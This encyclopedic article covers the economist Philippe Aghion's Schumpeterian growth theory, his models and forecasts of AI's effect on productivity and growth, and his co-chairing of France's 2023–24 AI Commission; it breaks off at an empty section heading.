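# Philippe Aghion: growth economist and co-chair of France's AI Commission

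## Education, academic posts and the theory of creative destruction

Philippe Aghion (born in Paris on 17 August 1956) is a French economist who studies why economies grow. With the Canadian economist Peter Howitt, he built a mathematical theory of creative destruction, the process in which each innovation makes an older technology, and the firm that depends on it, obsolete. The idea comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). Economists call the research that grew out of their model Schumpeterian growth theory. Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics. In 2023–24 Aghion co-chaired the AI Commission, the French government's expert committee on artificial intelligence.

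Many predictions about AI are predictions about growth. If software can do research, new ideas may arrive faster, but if the firms that own the software grow rich enough to shut out competitors, ideas may later arrive more slowly. Aghion's theory can describe both possibilities because it links research, monopoly profit and the displacement of firms in a few equations. According to the one-line summary of an article on INSEAD Knowledge's *Philippe Aghion* page, he thinks faster growth from AI depends on how quickly competition policy, education and investment adapt.

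### Career

Aghion first trained as a mathematician, at the École normale supérieure de Cachan, from 1976 to 1980. His curriculum vitae (Aghion, 2022) lists a French doctorate in mathematical economics from the University of Paris 1 in 1983 and a Harvard PhD in 1987. He was an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1987 to 1989, then joined the CNRS, France's national research organisation. In 1990 he became deputy chief economist of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) in London. De Haas recalls in *Philippe Aghion* that the bank was then working out how to help formerly planned economies become market economies. Aghion left that post in 1992 but stayed on as research co-ordinator until 2000. During those years he also held a fellowship at Nuffield College, Oxford (1992–96), and then a professorship at University College London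 from 1996.

Biographies give different dates for his return to Harvard. Some give 2002, the year he took up the Robert C. Waggoner chair. His CV lists him as a professor there from 2000, and Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Alum Wins Economics Nobel Prize* also dates his time there from 2000 to 2015. The dates probably differ because his London professorship overlaps with Harvard on the CV until 2002. In 2015 he moved to the Collège de France in Paris and became Centennial Professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), and in 2020 he added a professorship at the business school INSEAD. INSEAD's *Philippe Aghion* page now describes him as a visiting professor at LSE.

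Aghion's early papers were mostly about contracts and corporate finance. "Contracts as a Barrier to Entry", written with Patrick Bolton in 1987, examines how an established firm can use contracts to keep newcomers out. He returns to the problem of established firms blocking new ones throughout his work on growth.

### What earlier theory left out

Growth of almost 2% a year is enough to double income over a working life. Industrialised countries have grown at roughly that rate since the early nineteenth century, according to *From stagnation to sustained growth* (Enflo and Hassler, 2025), the Nobel committee's account for general readers. Before then, incomes rose and fell for centuries with hardly any trend.

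Adding equipment cannot explain the change. If a bakery keeps the same number of bakers, its second oven adds a lot of bread and its tenth adds very little. Economists therefore split growth into the part that comes from more labour and capital and the part that comes from total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Suppose output and capital each grow 3% a year, labour grows 1%, and capital earns a third of national income. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth, labour for about 0.7 and productivity for the remaining 1.3.

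Robert Solow's 1956 growth model included technical progress but took its rate as given, so nobody in the model decided to invent anything. The India Forum's *Innovation as Destiny* credits Paul Romer with bringing innovation into growth models in the 1980s. In Romer's best-known version, from 1990, researchers invent new products for profit, and these join the old ones on the market. No product becomes obsolete, so innovation drives no one out of business. In the United States, however, more than a tenth of companies go out of business every year, and about as many start up.

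### The 1992 model

Aghion and Howitt began work on their model in the autumn of 1987 at MIT, where Aghion was in his first year as an assistant professor and Howitt was visiting on sabbatical. *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*, a survey by Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013), gives the fullest plain derivation of the model. The steps below follow that derivation in slightly different notation.

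The economy has a fixed workforce, L. Of these workers, n do research and y make an intermediate good, such as a machine or a component. Competing firms use this good to produce final output, Y = A·y^α, where A is the quality of the best intermediate good available. The number α, between zero and one, determines how quickly the extra output from each additional unit of the good shrinks.

Research succeeds at random, and a long run of failures does not make the next success more likely. With n researchers, innovations arrive at an average rate of λn a year, where λ measures how productive research is. Each innovation multiplies A by γ, a number above one. The innovator can make a better input at the same labour cost as the old one, which drives the old producer out of the market. The innovator then earns a monopoly profit of π a year until another innovator replaces it.

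The value of an innovation, V, follows from what an investor would pay for that position. The owner collects π a year and faces a yearly risk λn of losing the whole asset. The return on it has to match the interest rate r, so rV = π − λnV, which rearranges to

V = π / (r + λn).

The threat of displacement works like an addition to the interest rate.

Workers settle how much research takes place. Each can earn the wage w in production or try research, which yields an innovation at rate λ. People move between the two until the rewards are equal:

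w = λV.

Strictly, V in this condition is the value of the *next* innovation, whose profits will be γ times today's. The condition limits the amount of research because, with more researchers, each monopolist is replaced sooner. This lowers the value of an innovation until research pays no better than a factory job.

Output jumps by the factor γ about λn times a year, so its average growth rate is

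g = λn · ln γ.

Suppose an innovation arrives every five years on average (λn = 0.2) and raises quality by 10% (γ = 1.1). The natural logarithm of 1.1 is 0.095, so the economy grows by 0.2 × 0.095, or about 1.9% a year, close to the historical rate. At 5% interest, a profit flow of 1 is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.2) = 4 to a monopolist who will be displaced by the next innovation, compared with 1/0.05 = 20 to one who could never be displaced. If innovations came twice as often, growth would double to 3.8%, and the displaceable monopolist's profit flow would be worth only 2.2.

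The incumbent does no research in this version of the model because it has less to gain than an outsider. The next innovation will earn 1.1 a year and be worth 4.4. An outsider who finds it gains the full 4.4, while the incumbent gains only 0.4 because the innovation replaces an asset worth 4 that it already holds. Kenneth Arrow had pointed out this "replacement effect" in 1962.

A testable prediction is that economies with more turnover should grow faster, since λn appears in both the growth rate and the rate at which firms lose their place. Protecting established firms should therefore slow a country's growth.

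### Too little research, or too much

An innovator's profits end when the next innovation arrives, but the improvement lasts and later innovators build on it. Economists call this a knowledge spillover, and it means that private firms have too little reason to do research. If α is 0.9 in the example, the monopolist can charge 11% above cost. Profit is then 9% of output, so a profit of 1 goes with output of about 11. A 10% improvement permanently adds 1.1 a year to output. At 5% interest that is worth 22, not counting what later innovators add by building on it, but the innovator collects only 4.4. This economy does far too little research, and a subsidy would help.

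A second effect works in the opposite direction. Of the innovator's 4.4, 4 replaces what the previous monopolist would have earned, which Aghion and Howitt call the business-stealing effect. The innovator's reward includes the whole profit of the market it takes over, while society gains only the new product's improvement over the old one. Where monopoly power is strong and each improvement is modest, this effect can outweigh the spillover, and a free market then puts more people into research than their results justify.

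Aghion and Howitt therefore concluded in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992) that growth can be either below or above its best rate. They also found that individual innovations tend to be too small. Anyone using the theory to argue for research subsidies first has to show that spillovers dominate in the industry concerned, since the balance, as Enflo and Hassler say, varies from market to market and over time.

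### Jones's objection

A less welcome implication of the model is that a larger workforce raises growth, which economists call a scale effect. A larger workforce means a larger market, which increases monopoly profit and therefore research. In the example, about 9% of workers do research and growth is 1.9% a year. Doubling the workforce while changing nothing else raises growth to 4.2%.

Between 1950 and 1993, the American workforce grew and the share of it doing research and development roughly tripled, but economic growth did not speed up. Jones (1995) argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the scale effect, which Romer's model shares, is inconsistent with the record of the industrialised economies.

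Charles Jones, an American growth economist, proposed a fix. In its simplest form, a researcher's output of new ideas rises with the existing stock of ideas A only as A^φ, with φ below one. A constant number of researchers then produces slower and slower percentage growth. Steady growth requires a steadily rising number of researchers, and its long-run rate equals population growth divided by (1 − φ). If population grows at 1% a year and φ is 0.5, that rate is 2%. Research still drives growth, but Jones (1995) stressed that the long-run rate depends only on things economists usually take as given, such as population growth. In this model, a research subsidy makes a country richer but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

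Schumpeterian economists accepted the evidence and changed the model. Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* starts from Jones's point that more research has not brought faster growth. He and others replied that a bigger economy also has more kinds of product and spreads its researchers across them. In the worked example, doubling the workforce would also double the number of product lines, so the number of researchers improving each product would stay the same and growth would stay at 1.9%. Aghion and Howitt adopted this version in their 1998 textbook *Endogenous Growth Theory*. The formula g = λn·ln γ still holds if n means researchers per product, and policy can again affect long-run growth.

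The reply's weak point is that it requires the number of product lines to grow exactly in proportion to population. If product lines grow more slowly, research per product rises and a scale effect returns, while faster growth in product lines reduces research per product and makes economic growth fade. Scale matters in any case, because any number of people can use an idea at once. As Jones (1998) observed in *Growth*, population size therefore generally affects either the growth rate or the level of income in models built on ideas.

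Jones's objection holds against the 1992 model as first written, and economists still use both corrections to it. The choice between them matters for AI because both treat researchers as the scarce input. Jones writes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* that AI could eventually augment or even replace human researchers. In his account, that would make growth less dependent on population. In the Schumpeterian account, the outcome would also depend on whether the extra research went into improving existing products or was spread over new ones.

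### Competition and the inverted U

In the 1992 model, competition reduces growth. When competition is stronger (a higher α), customers can more easily do without the monopolist's product, so profits fall and firms do less research. By the mid-1990s, studies of British firms by Stephen Nickell and others suggested instead that growth rises with competition.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, Aghion (2025) describes a contradiction at the heart of the paradigm. The hope of monopoly profit makes people innovate, but those who succeed can use that profit to block the next innovator. In his view, regulating a market economy is largely a matter of managing this contradiction.

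Aghion and several co-authors dealt with the puzzle by letting established firms innovate. In their model, two firms share each industry. A firm that has fallen behind must draw level before it can take the lead, and no leader gets more than one step ahead. If γ is again 1.1, a leader makes a profit of about 9.1% of the industry's sales and the laggard makes none. Firms that are level earn something in between, depending on how fiercely they compete.

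If evenly matched firms collude perfectly, each earns 4.5% of sales. Catching up is then worth 4.5% of sales to a laggard, and pulling ahead is worth another 4.5%. If evenly matched firms instead compete on price until neither makes a profit, pulling ahead is worth the full 9.1%, and catching up is worth nothing in itself. Competition therefore pushes evenly matched firms to innovate, which Aghion and his co-authors call the escape-competition effect, and tends to discourage laggards.

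The overall effect depends on how many industries are in each state, which competition also changes. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so most industries are level at any given time, and more competition mainly spurs innovation. When competition is already intense, one firm in a level industry soon pulls ahead, and laggards have little reason to catch up. Most industries then have a clear leader, and more competition mainly discourages the followers from innovating. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, in an inverted U.

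Aghion and colleagues derive the shape only for firms that discount the future heavily and for laggards that cannot copy the leader too easily. Competition discourages a patient laggard less, because such a firm values drawing level as a step towards taking the lead.

Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Howitt tested the prediction in 2005 on British firms in 17 broad industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents and competition by profit margins, with thinner margins counting as more competition. They found the inverted U, with a steeper rise in industries where firms were closely matched. They also found that the average technological gap between firms widened with competition. The model implies both of these additional findings, which makes the result more persuasive than the curve alone would be.

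Profit margins are still an awkward measure of competition, since a successful innovation raises them. A 2009 study by an overlapping team instead measured the entry of technologically advanced foreign firms, and followed more than 5,000 British lines of business from 1987 to 1993. To separate cause from effect, the team used changes in entry caused by British and European policy reforms. Productivity growth rose with entry among incumbents close to the technological frontier and fell among those far behind it. This finding supports the two opposing effects, and I would put more weight on it than on the exact curve.

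In Romer's model, competition erodes the profits that patents protect, but in the two-firm model competition and patents reinforce each other. Competition lowers profits when the firms are level, a patent raises the leader's profits, and both therefore increase the gain from pulling ahead. Aghion, Howitt and Prantl tested this in 2013 on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found that the European single market, which increased competition, raised innovation in countries with strong patent rights but not in those with weaker ones. Some economists doubt that innovation needs monopoly profit. Boldrin and Levine built a growth model in 2008 in which firms innovate under perfect competition, and argued from it that patents hold back innovation by reducing competition.

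## Models and forecasts of AI's effect on growth, 2017 to 2026

Aghion turned to AI in 2017, working with Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Charles Jones, the critic of the 1992 model. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for about 200 years, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. It became a book chapter in 2019.

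Machines took over one task after another during the twentieth century, yet growth stayed fairly steady, and so did the split of income between workers and owners of capital. An earlier model by the economist Joseph Zeira implied that automation should raise both the growth rate and capital's share of income. To match the historical record, the three economists needed a model in which automation could continue for a century without raising either.

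### Bottleneck tasks

Their model is task-based: production consists of many tasks, and either people or machines do each one. Total output is

Y = A·(∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ),

where Xᵢ is the amount of task i and A is the general level of technology. The number ρ fixes the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Aghion and colleagues take ρ to be negative. The elasticity is then below one, and the scarcest tasks limit output.

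Suppose the elasticity is one half (ρ = −1), A is 1 and machines do half the tasks. If machines supply an amount K of each of their tasks and people supply L of each of theirs, then

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

If L stays at 1, output is 1 when K is 1, 1.82 when K is 10 and 1.98 when K is 100. It cannot exceed 2 however large K grows, because the human tasks are the bottleneck.

When K is 100, machines do half the tasks, but their owners receive only about 1% of income because the machines' output has become so cheap. William Baumol described this pattern in 1967 as a "cost disease", in which sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy while slow-improving services grow.

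Automating more tasks raises the ceiling. If machines take over 90% of the tasks, the same workers can concentrate on the remaining 10%. Each of those tasks then gets five times as much labour as before, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 50. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of income when machines do almost all the tasks.

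### Machines that do research

Automation could matter more in research than in production, since new ideas raise output everywhere. The three economists write the yearly addition to the stock of ideas as

Ȧ = A^φ · F(BK, CS).

Here S is the number of researchers, K is the capital used in research, and F combines them with an elasticity of substitution below one. B and C depend on how many research tasks machines do. φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones, as in Jones's correction to the 1992 model.

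As long as some research tasks need people, researchers remain the bottleneck. Long-run growth is then (g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ), where g_S is the growth in the number of researchers and g_C is the rate at which automation makes them more effective by leaving them fewer tasks. If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, another 1% a year from automation raises growth from 2% to 4%. If φ is below one, a single burst of automation makes the economy richer but does not change its long-run growth rate.

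If no task needs people, growth can accelerate without bound. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth singularity. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate keeps rising but is finite at every date. This happens when technology keeps improving and machines do every task in producing goods. Output then equals the level of technology, A, times the capital stock, K. It grows at g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of A, s the share of output invested and δ the rate at which capital wears out. With g at 1%, s at 20%, δ at 5% and A at 0.3, the economy grows by 2% a year. After 70 years, A has doubled to 0.6 and the economy grows by 8% a year.

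In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. This happens when machines do every research task and φ is above zero. Ideas raise output, which funds more machines, which produce more ideas. If capital keeps pace with technology, the rate at which technology increases, Ȧ, is proportional to A^(1+φ). If φ is 0.5 and technology initially grows by 2% a year, the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years.

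With an elasticity of exactly one, a Type II explosion does not even need complete automation. Let machines do a fraction a of production tasks and b of research tasks, and let σ measure how strongly ideas raise output. The condition is

σ/(1 − a) × b/(1 − φ) > 1.

"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", a 2017 paper by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, includes a model in which output can become infinite in finite time even if only some tasks are automated. Suppose half the tasks in both production and research are automated (a = b = ½), and φ, which measures how much existing knowledge helps produce new ideas, is also one half. Output then becomes infinite in finite time if σ, the exponent on technology in the production function, is above one half. This result assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If it is below one, the last few tasks that need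 people can limit growth.

The three economists gave several reasons to doubt that either explosion will occur. AI may never be able to do every essential task. Good ideas may also become harder to find, which would make φ zero or negative and rule out the Type II case. AI might be better at searching for ideas, but they wrote that this "wouldn't change what is in the pond". They allowed that AI could escape a different limit, the years a human needs to master existing discoveries.

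The laws of physics also limit some essential inputs. Computing speed has risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, but economic growth did not speed up with it. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient over the same period, and thermodynamics limits how much further they can improve.

Creative destruction raises another doubt. Suppose every innovation needs a first step that machines can do and a second that needs people. Faster machines then shorten the time before the next innovation displaces the last one, so human research pays less. In the 1992 model's worked example, the monopoly worth 4 would be worth 0.08 if an innovation arrived every month instead of every five years. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) find a related effect in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. In their model, some automation encourages firms to combine distant ideas, but under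 certain conditions more automation pushes them back towards small, safe improvements, because rivals will soon overtake whatever they invent.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

The 2017 model takes the pace of automation as given. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have since tried to measure it in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If the historical pattern continues, they project growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in their model becomes infinite, but not until about 2060. Their numbers are preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each period.

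In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much earlier date. They model a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, a singularity follows within six years when machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

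The earlier example shows why the speed of automation can make this difference. With an elasticity of one half, the ceiling on output quadruples each time the human share of tasks halves. The ceiling rises by 1.4% a year if each halving takes a century and quadruples every year if each takes a year, although someone still has to build enough machines for output to reach it. Jones and Tonetti base their pace on past automation, while Davidson and colleagues base theirs on recent AI, and this accounts for much of the gap between their dates.

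The philosopher Toby Ord questions the mathematics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, although the usual equations rule this out. If Ȧ equals A·log A, for example, growth accelerates forever but output is finite at every date. A true singularity requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. That is hard to imagine if the loop includes building a chip factory, though growth could still become extremely fast before the delay mattered.

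More efficient AI may also be a poor substitute for more capable AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the task model to AI research, with computing power in place of capital. It separates the share of research tasks AI can do (capability) from the amount of work it gets out of each chip (efficiency). A model with only efficiency gains implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher.

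Bottlenecks therefore seem more likely to delay faster growth than to prevent it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, still expects a long delay, because growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that hold back output. The length of the delay depends on the tasks that are hardest for AI, and fast progress in software is little evidence of progress on those.

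### The 2024 estimates

In June 2024, Aghion and Simon Bunel, an economist at the Banque de France, estimated in *AI and Growth* how much AI would add to productivity growth over ten years by automating the production of goods and services. Their estimate did not include the automation of research.

They first compared AI with earlier technologies. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories kept lining up their machines along a central shaft. Owners could rearrange the floor and build assembly lines only once each machine had its own small motor. European labour productivity then grew by 3.1% a year between 1921 and 1932, up from 1.8% before the First World War. In the United States, computers and the internet coincided with a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity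 growth if its effect matched electricity's, or 0.8 if it matched that of computers and the internet.

Both earlier waves ended, and growth fell back below its previous rate. Aghion and Bunel expect the gain from adopting AI to be temporary too. Their comparison is loose because they attribute each acceleration entirely to a single technology.

Their second method uses a formula from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate. It multiplies four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the fraction of those tasks where using it would be profitable, the labour cost it saves on them, and labour's share of the value produced. The product is the total gain in total factor productivity over ten years.

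| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, main case | Their range | Main case ÷ Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% | 3.0 |
| Fraction where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 27–40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share | 57% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Points added a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 | 9.7 |

The largest change is in the first row. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up. Aghion and Bunel preferred an International Monetary Fund study that starts from the abilities each job requires and finds about 60% exposure in the United States. That study does not weight tasks by their share of GDP, so they had to assume that weighting them would make little difference.

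The 23% in the second row comes from research on computer vision, which estimated that AI would have been worth its cost to American firms in only 23% of suitable tasks. Acemoglu applied the figure to the whole decade, in effect assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and at that rate AI would be worth its cost in about half of suitable tasks after ten years.

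For the third row, both sides relied on experiments with AI assistants. Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain for customer service staff in their first month with a 40% gain for people doing analysts' writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel used the 25% gain that customer service staff reached later and added a 56% gain for programmers, which Acemoglu had excluded because the programming task was so narrow.

They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it is the product of the inputs they found most plausible, not the middle of a statistical distribution. The figure was of the same order as the projection in the AI Commission's report a few months earlier.

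### The disagreement with Acemoglu

Acemoglu's figure is about a tenth of 0.68 because three inputs differ by factors of 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5, which multiply to nearly ten. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from Acemoglu's research centre, the MIT Stone Center, also attributes the gap to the inputs. Acemoglu wrote in Fortune (2024) that AI would meaningfully affect 4.6% of American tasks and save about 14% on each, which gives 0.66% over ten years.

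Aghion has the better case on costs. Changing only the cost input, from 23% to 50%, raises Acemoglu's estimate to about 0.15 points a year. The 60% exposure figure is harder to defend alongside the 40% saving. The experiments measured writing, customer chats and coding, which suit AI well, but 60% of all tasks must include many where AI helps less. Acemoglu's main argument is that complicated, context-dependent work will yield smaller savings.

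Other estimates from the period lie between the two. An OECD working paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. In the summary of a lecture at the Canadian research centre MS2Discovery, Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London expects AI to raise labour productivity growth by up to 1 point a year in the United States but only about 0.3 in Europe.

Acemoglu has hardly changed his view since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, puts Acemoglu's estimate at roughly 0.55% over the next decade. In a July 2026 essay, carried in Chinese by Huxiu as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu argues that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5% of work within ten years. He grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" in an exchange that Gans collected in October as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange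 on AI* (2026). His doubts are about reliability and how slowly firms reorganise.

Aghion has moved further away from Acemoglu. On 10 September 2026, in a video address to the Inclusion conference in Shanghai, he described 0.68 points a year as a lower bound. According to *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点* (Chen, 2026), he added at least 0.4 points a year for AI's help in producing new ideas, making 1.08 in all. Caixin's *2025年诺奖得主阿吉翁：警惕市场竞争不足阻碍AI创新* (2026) quotes the same two components. Over ten years, 0.68 points a year compounds to about 7%, and 1.08 to about 11%, which is about twenty times Acemoglu's figure. Aghion attached conditions about competition, education and labour markets.

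The extra 0.4 is less well supported than the 0.68. Two years earlier, Aghion and Bunel had called the effect on ideas difficult to quantify. They also expected it to raise growth permanently, which happens in the 2017 model only if machines keep taking over more research tasks or φ is at least one.

### Evidence so far

AI has improved much faster than either set of inputs allowed for. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

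The experiments behind the 2024 estimates measured people working with an AI assistant. An agent that completes a whole project can save far more than 40% of the labour. If it saved 80% and nothing else changed, Aghion and Bunel's main estimate would rise from 0.68 to 1.37 percentage points a year. But freelance projects done on a computer are only a small part of the economy, and an agent that fails on more than half of them still needs someone to check its work.

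Productivity statistics show much less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the American economist Jason Furman finds the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but that is spending on construction and equipment, which would count towards GDP even if no one used the data centres productively.

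This counts against the electricity comparison, at least in its timing. Aghion and Bunel described an extra 1.3 points of productivity growth a year starting in 2024, which would have made productivity about 3% higher by late 2026. The 0.68-point estimate implies a gain of less than 2% by now, and even less if adoption started slowly. Acemoglu's estimate implies about 0.2%. Productivity growth can easily vary by a percentage point from one year to the next, so the data cannot yet show which estimate is closest.

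Aghion's forecast, which would add 1.08 points to growth of 2% and bring it to about 3%, now looks cautious beside some newer ones. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for advanced economies. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, sets out scenarios for the United States to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a point to annual growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year.

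## The French AI Commission, 2023 to 2024, and what followed

Aghion and Bunel first compared AI with electricity and computers in a report for the French government, three months before publishing their 2024 paper. On 19 September 2023, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a committee on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. Aghion co-chaired it with Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The government gave the committee six months to propose changes to the national AI strategy. Its aims, according to the Ministère de la Culture (2023), were better training, more investment in French innovation and regulation against abuses. The committee soon became known as the AI Commission.

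### Members and method

The commission had fifteen members, counting the chairs, and fifteen rapporteurs, including Bunel. Several members worked for AI developers. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, Joëlle Barral directed research at Google DeepMind, and Arthur Mensch ran Mistral AI, a French start-up he had co-founded that spring. Cédric O, a former digital minister, had also co-founded Mistral, as he later told the Assemblée nationale under oath. Other members included public researchers, the copyright scholar Alexandra Bensamoun, the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier and Martin Tisné, who worked in philanthropy.

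The commission met on Fridays at the Collège de France, where Aghion teaches. Bouverot told members of parliament on 26 March 2024 that it had heard about 600 people and consulted another 7,000 through a government app (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). Two weeks earlier, the commission had given President Emmanuel Macron its 25 recommendations in *IA : notre ambition pour la France* (published in English as *AI: Our Ambition for France*, 2024). The members gave the text their "general approval" and described it as a majority consensus, so individual sentences may not reflect Aghion's own view.

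### Growth, jobs and the fear of falling behind

The commission started from expected French growth of 1.35% a year and added 0.8 or 1.3 percentage points, based on the comparisons with computers and electricity. After ten years, this would make GDP €250–420 billion higher than it would otherwise be. These figures are consistent with a starting GDP of about €2.7 trillion, which would grow to €3.09 trillion at 1.35% a year, €3.34 trillion at 2.15% and €3.51 trillion at 2.65%.

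The commission wrote in its summary that AI could double French growth, but that is the top of the range, and at the bottom growth rises by about 60%. Like Aghion and Bunel in their later paper, the commission treated this gain as temporary and did not estimate a lasting gain from new ideas.

The commission ran its own study of employment with data from Insee, the French statistics office. It compared 321 firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not. Employment had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, then grew faster among the adopters. However, firms that used AI for administration or marketing lost mid-level administrative and commercial jobs relative to the others.

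The commission acknowledged that a firm adopting AI may grow by taking customers from rivals, which then cut staff. The adopting firms had also started using AI before ChatGPT existed. The commission did cite one study of ChatGPT's effect on an online freelance platform, where both the number of jobs and workers' earnings fell after the chatbot's launch.

The commission concluded that AI could directly replace only about 5% of French jobs, close to the 5.1% that an International Labour Organization study had found to have high potential for automation. In an International Monetary Fund study that the commission also cited, 60% of jobs are highly exposed to AI, and about half of those have high automation potential. Exposed jobs will not necessarily be replaced, and neither study counts the new jobs that AI may create. Still, the commission based its reassurance about jobs on the lower estimate,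 and three months later Aghion and Bunel used the IMF's 60% to estimate growth.

The commission argued that France was falling behind, and its main evidence was investment. In 2022, venture capitalists put $2.8 billion into French AI companies and $56.8 billion into American ones. Relative to the size of its economy, France was investing three to four times less. French firms were also slow to adopt cloud computing, which AI services usually run on. Thirty percent used it, compared with more than 70% in the Nordic countries.

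The commission illustrated the danger of falling behind with imperial China, which restricted foreign trade in the seventeenth century and missed the industrial revolution. Aghion told parliament more generally that countries that stayed out of past technological revolutions ended up poorer and under foreign domination. The comparison with China is a stretch, since France was in no danger of closing itself to AI. France did have to decide how much to build at home and how much to buy from abroad. The commission rejected self-sufficiency and wanted France to specialise in a few parts of the industry, using foreign systems in the meantime.

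### The plan and its price

| Proposal | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| A European industry for AI chips | €7.7 billion |
| Digital and AI capacity in public services | €5.5 billion |
| Investment fund and business transformation | €3.6 billion |
| AI and data in health care | €3.0 billion |
| Use of AI by companies | €2.6 billion |
| AI in schools and university courses | €1.2 billion |
| Public research | €1.0 billion |
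| Computing power | €1.0 billion |
| International governance | €0.3 billion |
| Evaluation of AI systems | €0.015 billion |

The 25 recommendations total €27.4 billion, or about €5.5 billion a year. The commission rounded the annual figure to €5 billion, which it put at 0.3% of public spending.

France had about 16,700 specialised graduate places in AI in 2021. The commission estimated that by 2034 employers would need 56,000 people a year to develop AI, and another 25,000 who combined AI with a field such as law or biology. It also wanted public debates and "AI cafés" where people could try the technology.

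The commission proposed a €10 billion "France & AI" fund, with €7 billion from large companies and €3 billion from the state. If all 250 or so of the largest French-controlled companies took part, each would put in around €25 million. In the longer term, it wanted to change the tax rules on life insurance so that more household savings went into innovation.

**Computing power.** The commission set a target of 30,000 advanced Nvidia processors in private hands, enough for 5 companies training large general-purpose models (2,000 processors each), 50 adapting such models (200 each) and 1,000 simply using them (10 each). The processors would draw 21 megawatts. Meta alone planned to buy 300,000 processors in 2024. To attract data centres, the commission proposed a public guarantee that they would be used, help with electrical connections, and a tax credit for companies renting computing power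 in France.

Researchers needed prior authorisation to use health data in many cases where European law did not require it. The commission wanted to abolish this requirement and give the CNIL, the data protection authority, a mandate to support innovation as well as privacy. It also proposed a platform where AI developers could find French cultural archives and negotiate with rights holders.

The commission estimated that administrative work took up at least a third of a public researcher's time. It proposed an "AI exception" that would free researchers from much of this work, raise their pay and at least double public funding for AI research.

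**International governance.** A World AI Organization would set binding standards and would assess the state of knowledge about AI, much as the IPCC does for climate. Governments and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and researchers, companies, public-interest groups and local territories would hold the rest. A separate international fund would spend about €500 million a year on public-interest AI, and companies investing heavily in computing power would offer 1% of that power to developing countries.

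### Aghion's part

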